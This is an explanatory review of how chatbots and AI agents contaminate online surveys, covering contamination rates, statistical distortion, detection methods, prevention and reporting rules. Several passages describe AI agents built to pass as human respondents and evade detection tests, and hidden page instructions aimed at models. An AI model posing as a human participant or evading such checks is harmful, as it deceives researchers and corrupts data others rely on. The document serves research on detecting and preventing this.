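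They also argue, less convincingly, that the audit probably overstates the problem because it shows no sign of the usual measures against LLM use. They call these measures well established, citing the article by Veselovsky's team, which Rothschild and Gordon co-wrote. But the measures in that article cut LLM use by only about half, and Asher's team found a rate of 9% even with deterrents in place.

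*PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors published it themselves. They disclose that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company. Those ties are a reason to check their claims, but Sehgal's chat histories and Zhang's comparison support the same conclusion about Prolific without relying on the company's detection software.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that people who rush through surveys for the money are probably still the most common source of fraud. Litman said that AI is not yet the threat that some papers claim it is, but could become one "within a short time". Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their findings don't support the idea of an existential threat at present, but warn that platforms are poorly prepared for an increase in AI use.

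Low rates on Prolific also can't rule out agents that pass every test. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all their tests to build an agent that could get past them. The final version was never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, when the survey paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for a person. Using it would lose money at those prices, but that protection depends on what AI costs to run. Detection also depends on the tests staying secret, since agents whose designers had not seen them failed every time.

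## How does AI use change a study's results?

Whether a contamination rate of 1%, or even 10%, matters depends on how far the AI answers are from what people would have said, and on what the researcher calculates from the data.

### Mixing two kinds of answer

Suppose the town council asks residents to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they want a community garden on the empty lot. The ratings that people choose themselves have a mean of μ and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of σ. Ratings from AI have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. If a share p of the ratings comes from AI, the council observes

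observed mean = (1 − p)μ + pm

observed variance = (1 − p)σ² + ps² + p(1 − p)(m − μ)²

AI answers shift the observed mean by p(m − μ), the contamination rate times the gap between the AI's average and people's. The variance is the same sum as in the example of renters and homeowners, with people and AI as the two groups. The first two terms come from the variance within each group, and the last comes from the gap between their averages.

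In this hypothetical example, residents are divided about the garden (μ = 4, σ = 1.5), while chatbots' answers are mildly favourable and vary little (m = 5, s = 0.5). The last row of the table shows what happens if the chatbots' answers are even more favourable.

| AI share | AI's mean | Observed mean | Variance from people | Variance from AI | Variance from the gap | Observed standard deviation |
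|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 | 2.250 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.025 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 1.46 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.575 | 0.075 | 0.210 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 4.5 | 1.575 | 0.075 | 0.607 | 1.50 |

An error of 0.1 is small, but a large survey's margin of error would be even smaller. With 1,000 answers, a tenth of them from AI, the council would estimate the mean at 4.1, plus or minus 0.09, a range that excludes the true value of 4.0.

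The standard deviation does little to reveal the AI answers. When they make up 10% of the sample, it falls by 0.04, and the standard deviation of 1,000 human answers could easily differ that much by chance. In the last row it doesn't fall, because the gap between the average human and AI ratings adds as much variance as the uniform AI answers remove. The council would see a normal spread of ratings even though 30% of them came from AI and the mean was off by half a point.

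Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) argue in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that answers converge as the share of AI agents rises, so convergence can be a warning sign even if each answer looks normal. That may work for texts when the share is high. On a rating scale, convergence is a reason for suspicion, but its absence doesn't rule out AI use.

A small shift also matters more when the result is close. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Adding 10 to 52 AI agents instructed to favour one candidate, roughly 1% to 3% of a sample, would have changed which candidate was ahead. But this would take a deliberate attack, because participants who use a chatbot to save time don't all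 favour the same candidate.

### Experiments can lose an effect or gain one

Suppose the council shows a leaflet about community gardens to a randomly chosen half of the residents, and the leaflet raises their ratings by 0.6 points. Researchers usually express such an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 1.5 points, so the effect is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40 standard deviations.

If the AI answers are the same with or without the leaflet, only the human answers contribute to the difference between the two groups. The effect, measured in standard deviations of the human answers, shrinks to (1 − p) of its size, so a contamination rate of 10% reduces it from 0.40 to 0.36. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it is multiplied by (1/0.9)², an increase of about 23%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the council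 would need about 121 residents per group instead of 98. If it didn't know about the AI answers and stayed at 98, its chance would drop to about 71%. At a contamination rate of 30%, the effect would be 0.28 and the council would need slightly more than twice the original 98 residents per group.

AI answers can also exaggerate an effect. The general formula is

observed effect = (1 − p) × effect on people + p × effect on AI

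so the observed effect is too large whenever AI reacts more strongly than people do. Westwood tested this with an experiment on the democratic peace, the idea that democracies rarely go to war with one another. Participants say whether they would support an American strike on another country, which the text describes either as a democracy or as a non-democracy. Westwood's AI agent answered 300 times, each time with a new invented identity.

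| | Would strike a non-democracy | Would strike a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier replication | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| AI agent | 57% | 23% | 34 points |

If this agent wrote 10% of the answers, the researcher would observe 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points, which is more than 25% too high.

Westwood attributes the difference to the agent working out what the researcher hoped to find. Psychologists call the same problem in people a demand effect. When asked, the agent correctly named the hypothesis in over 84% of trials, but that doesn't show that the hypothesis influenced its answers. The original experiment dates from 2013, so its result may have been in the model's training data. The agent may also have exaggerated the experiment's effect, as synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare,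 the agent's effect was only 3 points larger than people's.

An AI agent might inflate a study's effect because it guesses the hypothesis or because it remembers famous results. Only an agent that guesses hypotheses would also inflate effects in completely new experiments.

Whether AI answers shrink or inflate an effect probably depends on how participants use AI. If someone reads the leaflet but pastes only the final question into a chatbot, the chatbot's answer can't reflect the leaflet, so the effect shrinks. An agent that completes the whole study also reads the leaflet, and its answers may shift more than people's do. Sehgal and colleagues found that participants mostly consult ChatGPT on particular answers, so shrinking is probably the more common problem for now. Researchers are also more likely to notice it, because a disappointing result usually prompts them to check their data,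 whereas Westwood points out that even conscientious researchers can miss a problem that confirms their hypothesis.

Rilla and colleagues warn that AI answers can even create an effect where people show none. If the wording of one version raises the AI's rating by one point, and 10% of answers come from AI, the experiment will show a difference of 0.1 points. That difference would go unnoticed in a small study but would be statistically significant with 5,000 people in each group.

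The same thing can happen if AI use differs between the groups. If one version of the council's survey asks for a long explanation first, and this raises AI use from 10% to 20%, the average rating for the garden rises from 4.1 to 4.2 although nobody has changed their mind.

### Rare views and repeated answers

Suppose 4% of residents want the council to sell the lot. If chatbots never suggest this and 30% of answers come from them, the observed share is 0.7 × 4% = 2.8%.

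The loss is more serious in a small study that asks people for their own ideas. In a sample of 50 people, there is a 13% chance that nobody mentions a view held by 4% of the population. If AI writes 30% of the answers, that chance rises to 24%. AI answers also inflate any theme that chatbots always bring up, by far more than they reduce the rare view. For example, if 10% of people mention benches but every chatbot does, the same share of AI answers means benches will appear in 37% of all answers.

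The assumption that a model never expresses a particular view is plausible. When Westwood's agent was asked 300 times to name America's main military rival, it answered China in 86.3% of cases and Russia in the rest. It also averaged 1.14 on the Need for Chaos scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and measures the wish to tear down the existing order, and it never agreed with two of the statements. Westwood suspects that safety training caused this and says that a simple change to the instructions corrected it, but most participants would have no reason to make such a change.

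AI answers also make a sample smaller than it looks. Statistical formulas usually assume that each answer is independent, so that random errors tend to cancel out. Answers from one model share its leanings, and these don't cancel out. If any two of n answers have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers with the same amount of information is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as two independent answers (30 / 15.5). Collecting more hardly helps, because even 1,000 such answers give no more information than two independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variation comes from something the answers share, such as the model's general view of gardens, and half from differences between individual answers.

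In a sample of 100 answers, those 30 AI answers can make the mean less accurate than it would be without them. Suppose that AI answers would vary as much as human ones if each came from a different model. A researcher who treats all 100 answers as independent will report a standard error (the typical size of the random error in the mean) of 0.10 standard deviations, but the true figure is about 0.23. With only the 70 human answers, it would be 0.12.

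This matters less when the researcher compares two groups in an experiment. If AI writes the same share of the answers in both groups and is biased the same way in both, the bias cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. It stays in the result of a survey that reports what share of the public wants a garden, because there is no second group to subtract.

### Published estimates of the damage

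Most published estimates come from simulations. Asher and colleagues found roughly 9% contamination on Prolific and simulated how it would change a study's results. Contamination at that level could make measured effects 10% smaller and increase the required sample size by up to 30%.

The first figure is almost exactly what the formula predicts when AI answers are unaffected by the treatment. The second is higher than expected, because at a rate of 9% the smaller effect alone would require only 21% more participants. Additional variance could explain the rest, because the suspected AI users scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else. If scores varied equally within the two groups, even a gap of one standard deviation would increase the total variance by about 8%, and the study would need 31% more participants instead of 21%.

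Westwood and Frederick's audit projected the opposite: according to Sehgal and colleagues, it found that contamination of 4.4% would inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. For that to happen, AI answers would have to differ from people's by about 52 points (2.3 / 0.044), because the error equals the contamination rate times the gap between AI and people. The gap can be that large on some questions, but in Westwood's experiment on military strikes, the effect was only 22 to 24 points larger among AI answers than among people's, depending on which human study he used for comparison. So the projection looks more like a bad case than a typical one. It is also hard to check because, as Rothschild and colleagues complain, the audit's questionnaire and analysis are not public.

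Sehgal and colleagues conclude from these two estimates that AI use can cause meaningful bias in some settings, but that the bias varies in direction and size. At the 1% AI use they observed themselves, an effect of 0.40 would shrink to 0.396, the council's average rating would rise from 4.00 to 4.01, and a 52-point gap would shift a percentage by half a point. Shifts this small would change few conclusions. But the 1% is an average, and a researcher whose own study has 30% AI use can't rely on it.

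Zhang and colleagues ended their survey on seven platforms by asking participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, where 41% of respondents failed at least one test for AI agents, and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. Without the respondents who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and its difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant.

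The formula for the mean implies that the flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of about 3.9. Zhang's team presents this as evidence that AI responses can shift a survey's results. The flagged respondents did shift this survey's results, but it's less certain that AI chose their ratings. People who let AI complete their surveys presumably find the practice more acceptable than most people do, so some of the high ratings could be sincere. The shift might be much smaller on a question unrelated to AI use, such as one about public transport.

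### Which studies suffer most?

A study's results are at serious risk when participants are likely to use AI and models answer the study's questions differently from people. Either condition alone does limited harm. For example, models write about race very differently from people, but an interview study of racial prejudice is at little risk because the interviewer can see who is talking.

Lin ranks text-rich tasks as most at risk from AI use and supervised or identity-checked studies as least at risk. Cognitive experiments that run in a web browser, such as tests of attention or memory, are an emerging vulnerability, since an AI agent can complete them only if it can operate the page and respond at believable speeds. The ranking is useful for choosing a method, but risk varies widely within each category. For example, summarizing a news article and describing one's own divorce are both text-rich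 tasks, but a chatbot with no information about the participant can help much only with the summary.

The effect of AI use also depends on what the study measures. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) recommends restricting AI use in studies of attitudes, behaviour, personality or personal experience, and wherever differences between people, demographic groups or cultures are part of the research question. AI help is more acceptable for factual questions, and it is necessary in studies of how people work with AI.

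Studies of attitudes to social groups are among the most vulnerable to distortion. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that LLM answers were warmer and more uniform than human ones. Lin warns that even a modest share of AI-written answers can make opinions look less extreme. If AI use grew over several years, a researcher tracking prejudice could mistake its effect for a rise in tolerance.

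AI use can distort comparisons between groups if some groups use it more than others. Janet Xu told Stanford GSB that the differences in reported use that the team found could bias public opinion data. Suppose renters and homeowners have the same views on the garden, but 30% of renters and 10% of homeowners let a chatbot answer. With the ratings from the table, renters would average 4.3 and homeowners 4.1, and the council would conclude that renters want the garden more.

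Research on individual differences examines how people's traits and abilities relate to one another, so it needs reliable answers from each person. AI answers can weaken a real relationship, because a chatbot's answer carries little information about the participant. They can also create a false one. Suppose two written tests measure unrelated skills, and the 9% of participants who use AI score 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others on both. If the scores otherwise vary as usual, the two tests will have a correlation of about 0.16. In a study of 300 people, that correlation would be statistically significant, and a psychologist might mistake it for evidence of a general writing ability.

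Clinical questionnaires often use a cut-off score to identify people who may have a disorder. The people above the cut-off are at one end of the distribution, where AI answers tend to be missing. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* argues that synthetic respondents' narrower range of answers makes them unsuitable for estimating how severe symptoms are, how common a disorder is, how well a cut-off works or how patients respond to treatment. AI answers that enter a study unnoticed would affect the same estimates.

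### When the data are for building AI

Developers and researchers also pay people online to produce data for AI systems. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 100 respondents had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing. Of these, 58 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate models' output and 38 to train machine-learning models.

Tests that compare a model with people are especially vulnerable to AI-written answers. Suppose a model gives a garden an average rating of 5 and people give it 4, but 30% of the ratings recorded as human come from the same model. The human average will appear to be 4.3, and the gap will shrink from 1 point to 0.7. The model will seem more like people than it is, because the test partly compares the model with itself.

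Contaminated data used in training could pass a model's tendencies on to later models. One researcher in the survey feared that "we might end up with aligning to a wrong target". If raters ask a chatbot which of two replies is better, preference training will reward the chatbot's choices as if they were human feedback. Lin also expects contaminated research data to end up in the training data of future models over time. The prediction is reasonable, but these paid answers are a small part of what models learn from, and the internet already contains a great deal of AI text.

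### Was the data any good before?

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers about how AI-written text affects work that relies on human-written data. Most were in natural-language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language). Of the 127 answers analysed, 29 raised concerns about whether results would still be valid, 24 said that answers would become more alike, 16 said that AI adds noise, and 10 mentioned distorted results. The counts reflect what came to mind, so they don't measure how many people would agree with each point. Researchers who were already worried were also probably more likely to take part.

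Two respondents argued that crowdsourced data was already poor, so AI can't make it much worse. One said crowdsourcing had always been "a prioritization of cost and scale over quality or validity". Another remark from the survey was "Same as before, people cheated all along."

This is a minority view, but it deserves a serious answer. Many of the people who now use chatbots might otherwise have clicked through at random, and in that case the fair comparison is between AI answers and careless ones. Here are both, each at 10% of the sample, using the examples from earlier in this section:

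| Result | People only | With 10% random answers | With 10% AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the garden | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Standard deviation of the ratings | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| Effect of the leaflet, if these answers ignore it | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Effect in the experiment on military strikes | 9 points | 8.1 points | 11.5 points |
| Share who want to sell the lot (yes or no) | 4% | 8.6% | 3.6% |

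The objection is right about the leaflet, because random answers shrink its measured effect as much as AI answers do. But random answers distort the measured support for selling the lot, the rare view, considerably more than AI answers do. Half of the people who click at random say yes to the sale, which more than doubles its apparent support, while AI answers lower that support only slightly.

The experiment on military strikes shows the main difference between AI answers and random ones. Westwood argues that careless participants and simple bots add random noise, which makes effects harder to detect, whereas AI agents that reason about the questions add systematic bias. Random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale and an effect towards zero, whatever the study is about. AI answers pull results in a direction that depends on the model's usual answers on the subject, which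 a researcher usually can't know in advance. A study that finds an effect despite random answers has probably underestimated it, but the researcher can't assume this if the answers may have come from AI.

Researchers have often relied on this reasoning. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (2023) accepts that some automatic replies may have passed its checks, but says that they "only introduced a bit of noise" and that noise is not a primary concern in studies that report differences between conditions. This was sensible for data from 2022, most of which predates ChatGPT, but it would be much harder to defend for a study whose participants use today's models.

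Careless and dishonest people also have biases, so the contrast between noise and bias is not quite as neat as Westwood makes it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the problematic respondents that Leib Litman's team investigated said yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more studies. They also gave lower estimates of the height of Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as most people do. So even poor human data can contain some of the psychological effects researchers are looking for, and would not always dilute them as much as purely random answers would.

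## What can researchers do about it?

The easiest measure is to ask participants not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested such requests in their experiment with medical summaries, along with obstacles that made an LLM harder to use. Participants saw no request, an indirect request or a direct one. The page was either unchanged, showed the abstract as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The team randomly assigned 720 people to the nine combinations.

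An estimated 27.6% of participants used an LLM when there was no request and no obstacle, compared with 15.9% when there was a direct request and the text was shown as an image. The indirect request, "Please do your best to summarize the abstract in your own words", made almost no difference, while the direct request and both obstacles each reduced LLM use significantly. The obstacles may work partly by removing the time saved by using an LLM. Across the experiment, participants who admitted using one finished 21.9% faster than the others, but there was no significant time saving where there was an obstacle.

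None of the measures made the summaries detectably more varied, as expected with such small groups. The direct request also led participants to keep 5.8% fewer of the essential keywords. The team suspects it made them reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract, although nobody had told them not to. The experiment dates from 2023, when few chatbots could read images, so showing text as an image is probably less of an obstacle now.

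Xu and Malkin began their drone survey on Prolific with a separate page explaining that they needed the real opinions of real people and asking participants to agree to answer without AI. Suspected LLM use fell from four people out of 50 to none, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the request had no effect.

The request had a clearer effect on AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had each of three commercial agents try each version of the survey 30 times. Claude completed the ordinary version 17 times but never completed the version with the request. Perplexity completed the ordinary version 21 times and the one with the request seven times. Gemini refused both versions every time. These were standard products given short instructions, unlike the agent that Westwood built to pass as human, so a request may do little to stop someone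 determined to cheat.

### Should a survey block pasting?

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 participants on Mechanical Turk, but 29.4% of the responses were still of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question, or "traffic jam" in reply to one about rules for combining data. Preventing people from pasting in a chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily make them think about the questions. Xu and Malkin suspect that blocking works better on other platforms, where more participants answer in good faith.

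Blocking pasting also removes one of the best signs of AI use. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% of these participants may still have used an LLM, compared with 83.7% where pasting was possible. But they had to examine each response by hand to get the lower figure, so the two aren't directly comparable. Veselovsky's team adds that strict measures may make people less willing to admit afterwards that they used an LLM.

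Xu and Malkin recommend letting participants paste text and recording when they do. For most surveys this seems better than blocking pasting, since a researcher can analyse the data with and without the suspected answers, but can't do much about AI use that left no trace. Blocking makes more sense for a task that strongly tempts people to use a chatbot, such as writing a long summary.

Researchers can also write questions that chatbots answer poorly. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* calls this the most effective step a researcher can take. It suggests asking participants what they hoped to find the last time they opened a social media app, and whether they found it, instead of asking for their view on social media. A chatbot doesn't have this information, so participants may find it easier to answer honestly than to explain the situation to it.

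However, a chatbot can invent an experience. CloudResearch, which sells survey samples and fraud detection, says that asking people to describe the last meal they cooked was once one of the best defences against fraud, but that such questions eventually stopped working after ChatGPT came out. The participants who described nearly identical Python tasks at work were also answering a question about their own lives. Personal questions may reduce the temptation to use AI, but a plausible answer is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it.

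### What do the checks catch?

The main ways of detecting AI use rely on different evidence, and few have error rates from real participants:

| Check | What it catches | Published result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for medical summaries | Text that resembles an LLM's | Flagged 55% of summaries where participants had copied and pasted, and 9% of the others | Veselovsky and colleagues, who built it |
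| Number of switches to another tab | People who often leave the survey page | 79.9% of participants sorted correctly, judged by pasting and self-reports | Xu and Malkin |
| Prolific's LLM check | Pasting, tab switching and similar behaviour on open-ended questions | 98.7% of flags correct | Prolific, which provides it |
| Prolific's bot check | Automated behaviour on any question | 100% accuracy | Prolific |
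| Five tests for AI agents | Answers and behaviour unusual for a human | 2.4% of humans failed at least one | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, with people they tested in person |

Keystroke records, which aren't in the table, show when text wasn't typed into the page. Asher and colleagues argue that these records provide evidence of cheating that others can verify, unlike an impression that an answer sounds like ChatGPT. But the records don't show where the text came from. Xu and Malkin couldn't calculate how often their copy-paste rules were wrong because they didn't know who had used an LLM.

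Other behaviour is much less informative. Tab switching was 79.9% accurate, but a check that never flagged anyone would have been right 76.9% of the time, because 153 of the 199 participants were not suspected of using an LLM. Suspected users and other participants also clicked the mouse about equally often.

Keystroke logs raise a privacy problem too, since they can contain things a participant typed and then deleted. Xu and Malkin disclosed in their consent form that they would record what participants typed. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that recording the pattern of input, without the content, is usually enough.

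Text classifiers can work well when they learn from many examples of the same task, as Veselovsky's did. Most surveys have no such examples, and their answers are short. Xu and Malkin cite one study that found automatic detectors completely unusable and another that found even the best ones unreliable in realistic settings. Researchers can test a detector on surveys from before ChatGPT, where any answer it flags is almost certainly a false alarm. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* applied two methods to seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of suspected AI answers in those conducted after 2022.

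Human readers can help spot AI-written answers, though Xu and Malkin cite research in which readers did only slightly better than chance. In the drone survey, two raters suspected 17.9% of participants of using a chatbot, and the copy-paste and self-report checks had also flagged 80% of these. The researchers think the raters did well because participants made little effort to disguise the chatbot's style.

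The simplest question for detecting AI is whether the participant used it. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples said yes, but the commercial agents did in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Ordinary attention checks rarely catch AI, which passes about 99.8% of them, according to Prolific.

Sources disagree about whether to use hidden instructions, which researchers place in the page so that a model reads them and a person does not. Xu and Malkin didn't test them but consider them worth trying because they take little effort. Prolific advises against them, partly because they can confuse people who use a dark display or a screen reader. It also argues that they don't reliably separate humans from machines, but it relies on a 2020 paper, which predates ChatGPT and is weak evidence about today's models. Still, the harm to people with disabilities is a good reason not to exclude anyone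 solely for following a hidden instruction.

Prolific also discourages researchers from adding their own checks of typing speed, saying that its tools already analyse it and that typing speed is unreliable on its own. The advice may be sound, but it leaves researchers dependent on a check from a company that benefits when its participants look reliable. That check also covers only open-ended questions, whereas Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed-form answer.

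### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of assisted answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If a share p of the answers is assisted, the share of flags that are correct is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Assisted answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Assisted share after removing flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
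| 10 (1%) | 9 | 20 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 18 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 14 | 95% | 4.2% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. When 1% of answers are AI-written, most of its flags are wrong because there are 99 unassisted answers it could flag by mistake for every AI-written one.

The same arithmetic applies to Prolific's 98.7%, which is the share of flags that were correct and so depends on what proportion of the test answers were AI-assisted. The help page doesn't give that proportion. If half the test answers were assisted and the check flagged 90% of them, it wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the rest. With the same error rates, only about 43% of its flags would be correct in a study where 1% of answers are assisted.

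A detector can still estimate how common AI use is without identifying the users reliably. In the first row, it flags 2.9% of answers, almost three times the true rate. A researcher who knows its error rates can correct for this:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. Veselovsky's team made a similar correction for a smaller study, raising the estimate from 33.3% to 35.4%. When few answers are AI-assisted, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the result substantially. If the detector's real false alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same number of flagged answers would give an estimate of only 0.4%.

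WU Vienna recommends using several indicators instead of one, but accuracy depends on how researchers combine them. If a researcher flags only answers that fail two independent checks, each with the error rates above, 95% of the flags are correct even when just 1% of answers are assisted, but only 81% of the assisted answers are caught. If the researcher instead flags anyone who fails at least one of five such checks, almost 10% of honest participants will be flagged. Many checks aren't independent, though. For example, someone who writes answers in a separate program will both switch tabs and paste.

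### What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

Losing 20 honest answers out of 990 does little harm to the data if the errors are random, but a falsely accused participant can lose pay and future work. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%. If researchers rejected every submission flagged by a detector with a 2% false alarm rate, an honest person who completed 100 studies would get two rejections on average. Two rejections would lower their approval rate to 98%, too low to qualify. The chance of at least two rejections would be about 60%.

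Some people are also more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Prolific mentions fast typists and people who work from notes, and tells researchers not to use its bot check in studies that require accessibility tools. Even correct flags can change who is left in a sample. In the survey that Stanford GSB describes, some groups reported more AI use than others, so excluding everyone who used AI would remove more of those groups' views.

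Researchers can avoid the worst of this by deciding whether to pay participants separately from whether to use their answers. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the people they suspected. Prolific likewise says that researchers can consider signs of AI use when choosing which answers to analyse, but that these signs alone are not grounds for rejection. It also helps to have a person review each flagged answer, if the reviewer can see evidence such as a paste record and doesn't judge by style alone.

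### Payment and vetting

Protecting honest participants also means paying some who use AI. Sehgal and colleagues report that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions overall. They also report 60 payment decisions in cases where the participant's chat history showed that the study had prohibited AI, and researchers approved all of them. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%, but even that would hardly deter anyone. The researchers probably didn't know that these participants had used AI.

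This also makes approval rates nearly useless for screening out AI users. Xu and Malkin required an approval rate above 98%, but still suspected 83.7% of their Mechanical Turk participants of using LLMs. They attribute some of the under-reporting to Prolific's complicated rejection rules, and want platforms to make it easier to report suspected use, with safeguards against abuse.

Sehgal's team recommends vetting workers by combining evidence from many studies, because a few people account for most AI use. Excluding the top 5% of these users cut the rate from 1.00% to 0.40%. That is the best possible case, because the researchers already knew the users' full chat histories when they picked them, while a platform would have to identify them in advance.

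A single study can't reliably distinguish heavy ChatGPT users from honest participants. The heaviest users consulted ChatGPT in only about one in 18 submissions, so the detector in the example would flag 7% of their submissions, compared with 2% of an honest person's. Over 1,000 submissions, though, it would flag the heavy user about 69 times and the honest person about 20 times, a difference far too large to be chance.

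Only the platform sees that many submissions. It would also need to check why people were flagged, because an honest person who always drafts answers elsewhere could get more flags than a heavy ChatGPT user. An individual researcher can run a short first study and invite only the people who did well to the main one, as WU Vienna suggests. This should remove careless participants, but it will miss most people who use AI occasionally.

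### Why no single filter fixes an online poll

Many commercial polls use opt-in samples, made up of people who signed up to take surveys for rewards. Some of these people are bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a study for Pew Research Center, tested three ways of removing them. It used a survey of 11,114 respondents from a commercial marketplace in November 2024, shortly after the US presidential election.

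The first method used trap questions, such as whether the respondent used Fizzypress, an invented social network, or had visited the International Space Station. One in ten claimed to have visited the station. The second was Sentry, a CloudResearch product that tests people before a survey begins. The third was to ask for a name and address and keep only people who matched a national file of registered voters.

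| | No filter | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 100% | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of an option listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

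Trap questions and Sentry improved the data by similar amounts, but Sentry removed nearly three times as many people, so it probably discarded more good respondents. Matching to the voter file, the most demanding method, made two of the measures worse. About half the respondents declined to give their contact details, and they were more careful than the rest. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details.

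The last row shows that removing bad data can make a result less accurate. Trump won the election by about two points. The unfiltered poll had a tie, and every filter moved it further from the actual result. Genuine respondents in this sample leaned too far towards Harris, while bogus ones disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents say they voted for the winner, because in an earlier study about the 2020 election they favoured Biden.

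AI played little visible part in this. Only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, though Mercer warns that subtler ones may have been missed. An LLM would be unlikely to claim it had been to the space station, so trap questions like this can't be expected to catch one. But researchers who remove suspected AI answers face the same problem. They should report the result with and without those answers, and not assume that the result without them is closer to the truth.

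### Recruiting and interviewing differently

Researchers can also change how people enter the study. A probability panel recruits people at random from a list that covers the population, so nobody can join just to collect rewards. Mercer considers such panels generally immune to bogus respondents. In a 2023 comparison by Pew, 1% to 2% of panel members said yes to at least ten of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 8% of opt-in respondents. Pew runs a probability panel, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is large.

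Genuine panel members recruited at random can still ask a chatbot for help with a difficult question. Researchers don't have to recruit the whole sample at random, though. SSRS, an American survey company, describes surveying a smaller probability sample alongside an opt-in sample and using it, together with machine learning, to find bad data in the opt-in sample.

Supervision deals with AI use more directly. The students in Xu and Malkin's in-person pilot study, for example, did not browse other websites. For online studies, Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms offer locked-down browsers like those used in some university exams, and they mention screen recording as a last resort. Both are intrusive, and some participants would refuse, so those who remain may be less typical. Researchers who use laboratory sessions instead give up much of the speed and reach that made online studies attractive.

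Researchers can have participants speak their answers instead of typing them. A follow-up question about what a participant has just said also leaves less time to consult anything. Human interviewers made this expensive, but an AI system can now ask the questions. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes an early comparison in which AI interviewers followed the guidelines about as well as human ones and obtained answers of similar quality. In an experiment with 1,200 participants, follow-up questions from an AI made answers more specific and detailed. Neither result shows that speaking reduces AI use. An AI interviewer can also vary its questions from one person to the next, which makes the answers harder to compare.

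### What should researchers report?

That report, published in May 2026, comes from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers. David Rothschild, who also replied to Westwood, is one of the task force's two chairs. The report would require researchers to disclose whether AI acted as an interviewer, respondent or analyst, how people checked the AI's work, and how many humans answered.

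AAPOR's members adopted new rules the following month. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires researchers to describe their quality checks, including any screening for bots or fabricated profiles, or state that they made none. They must also report the number of human responses, and may not call AI-generated data a poll or survey. In a summary of the changes, AAPOR (2026) says it will now review the code more often than every five years because AI is developing so quickly.

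These rules are clearest about AI that researchers use themselves. Rothschild and colleagues offer only brief guidance on participants' own use. Researchers can address editing and ghostwriting through instructions and disclosure, while deceptive use requires detection and other controls. The code's list of checks mentions bots and fake profiles but not real people who paste in a chatbot's answer, so a researcher could follow the code and still count every assisted answer as a human response. Xu and Malkin go further by asking authors to describe the specific steps they took against LLM use.

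### How wrong could the result be?

No method catches every assisted answer, but researchers can calculate how much the ones they missed could matter. Suppose 54% of the answers to the town council's survey support a community garden, and a share p of all the answers comes from AI. If every AI answer supports the garden, the true support among the people who answered for themselves is (0.54 − p) / (1 − p). If none does, it is 0.54 / (1 − p). The truth must lie between the two:

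| Answers from AI | Lowest possible support | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
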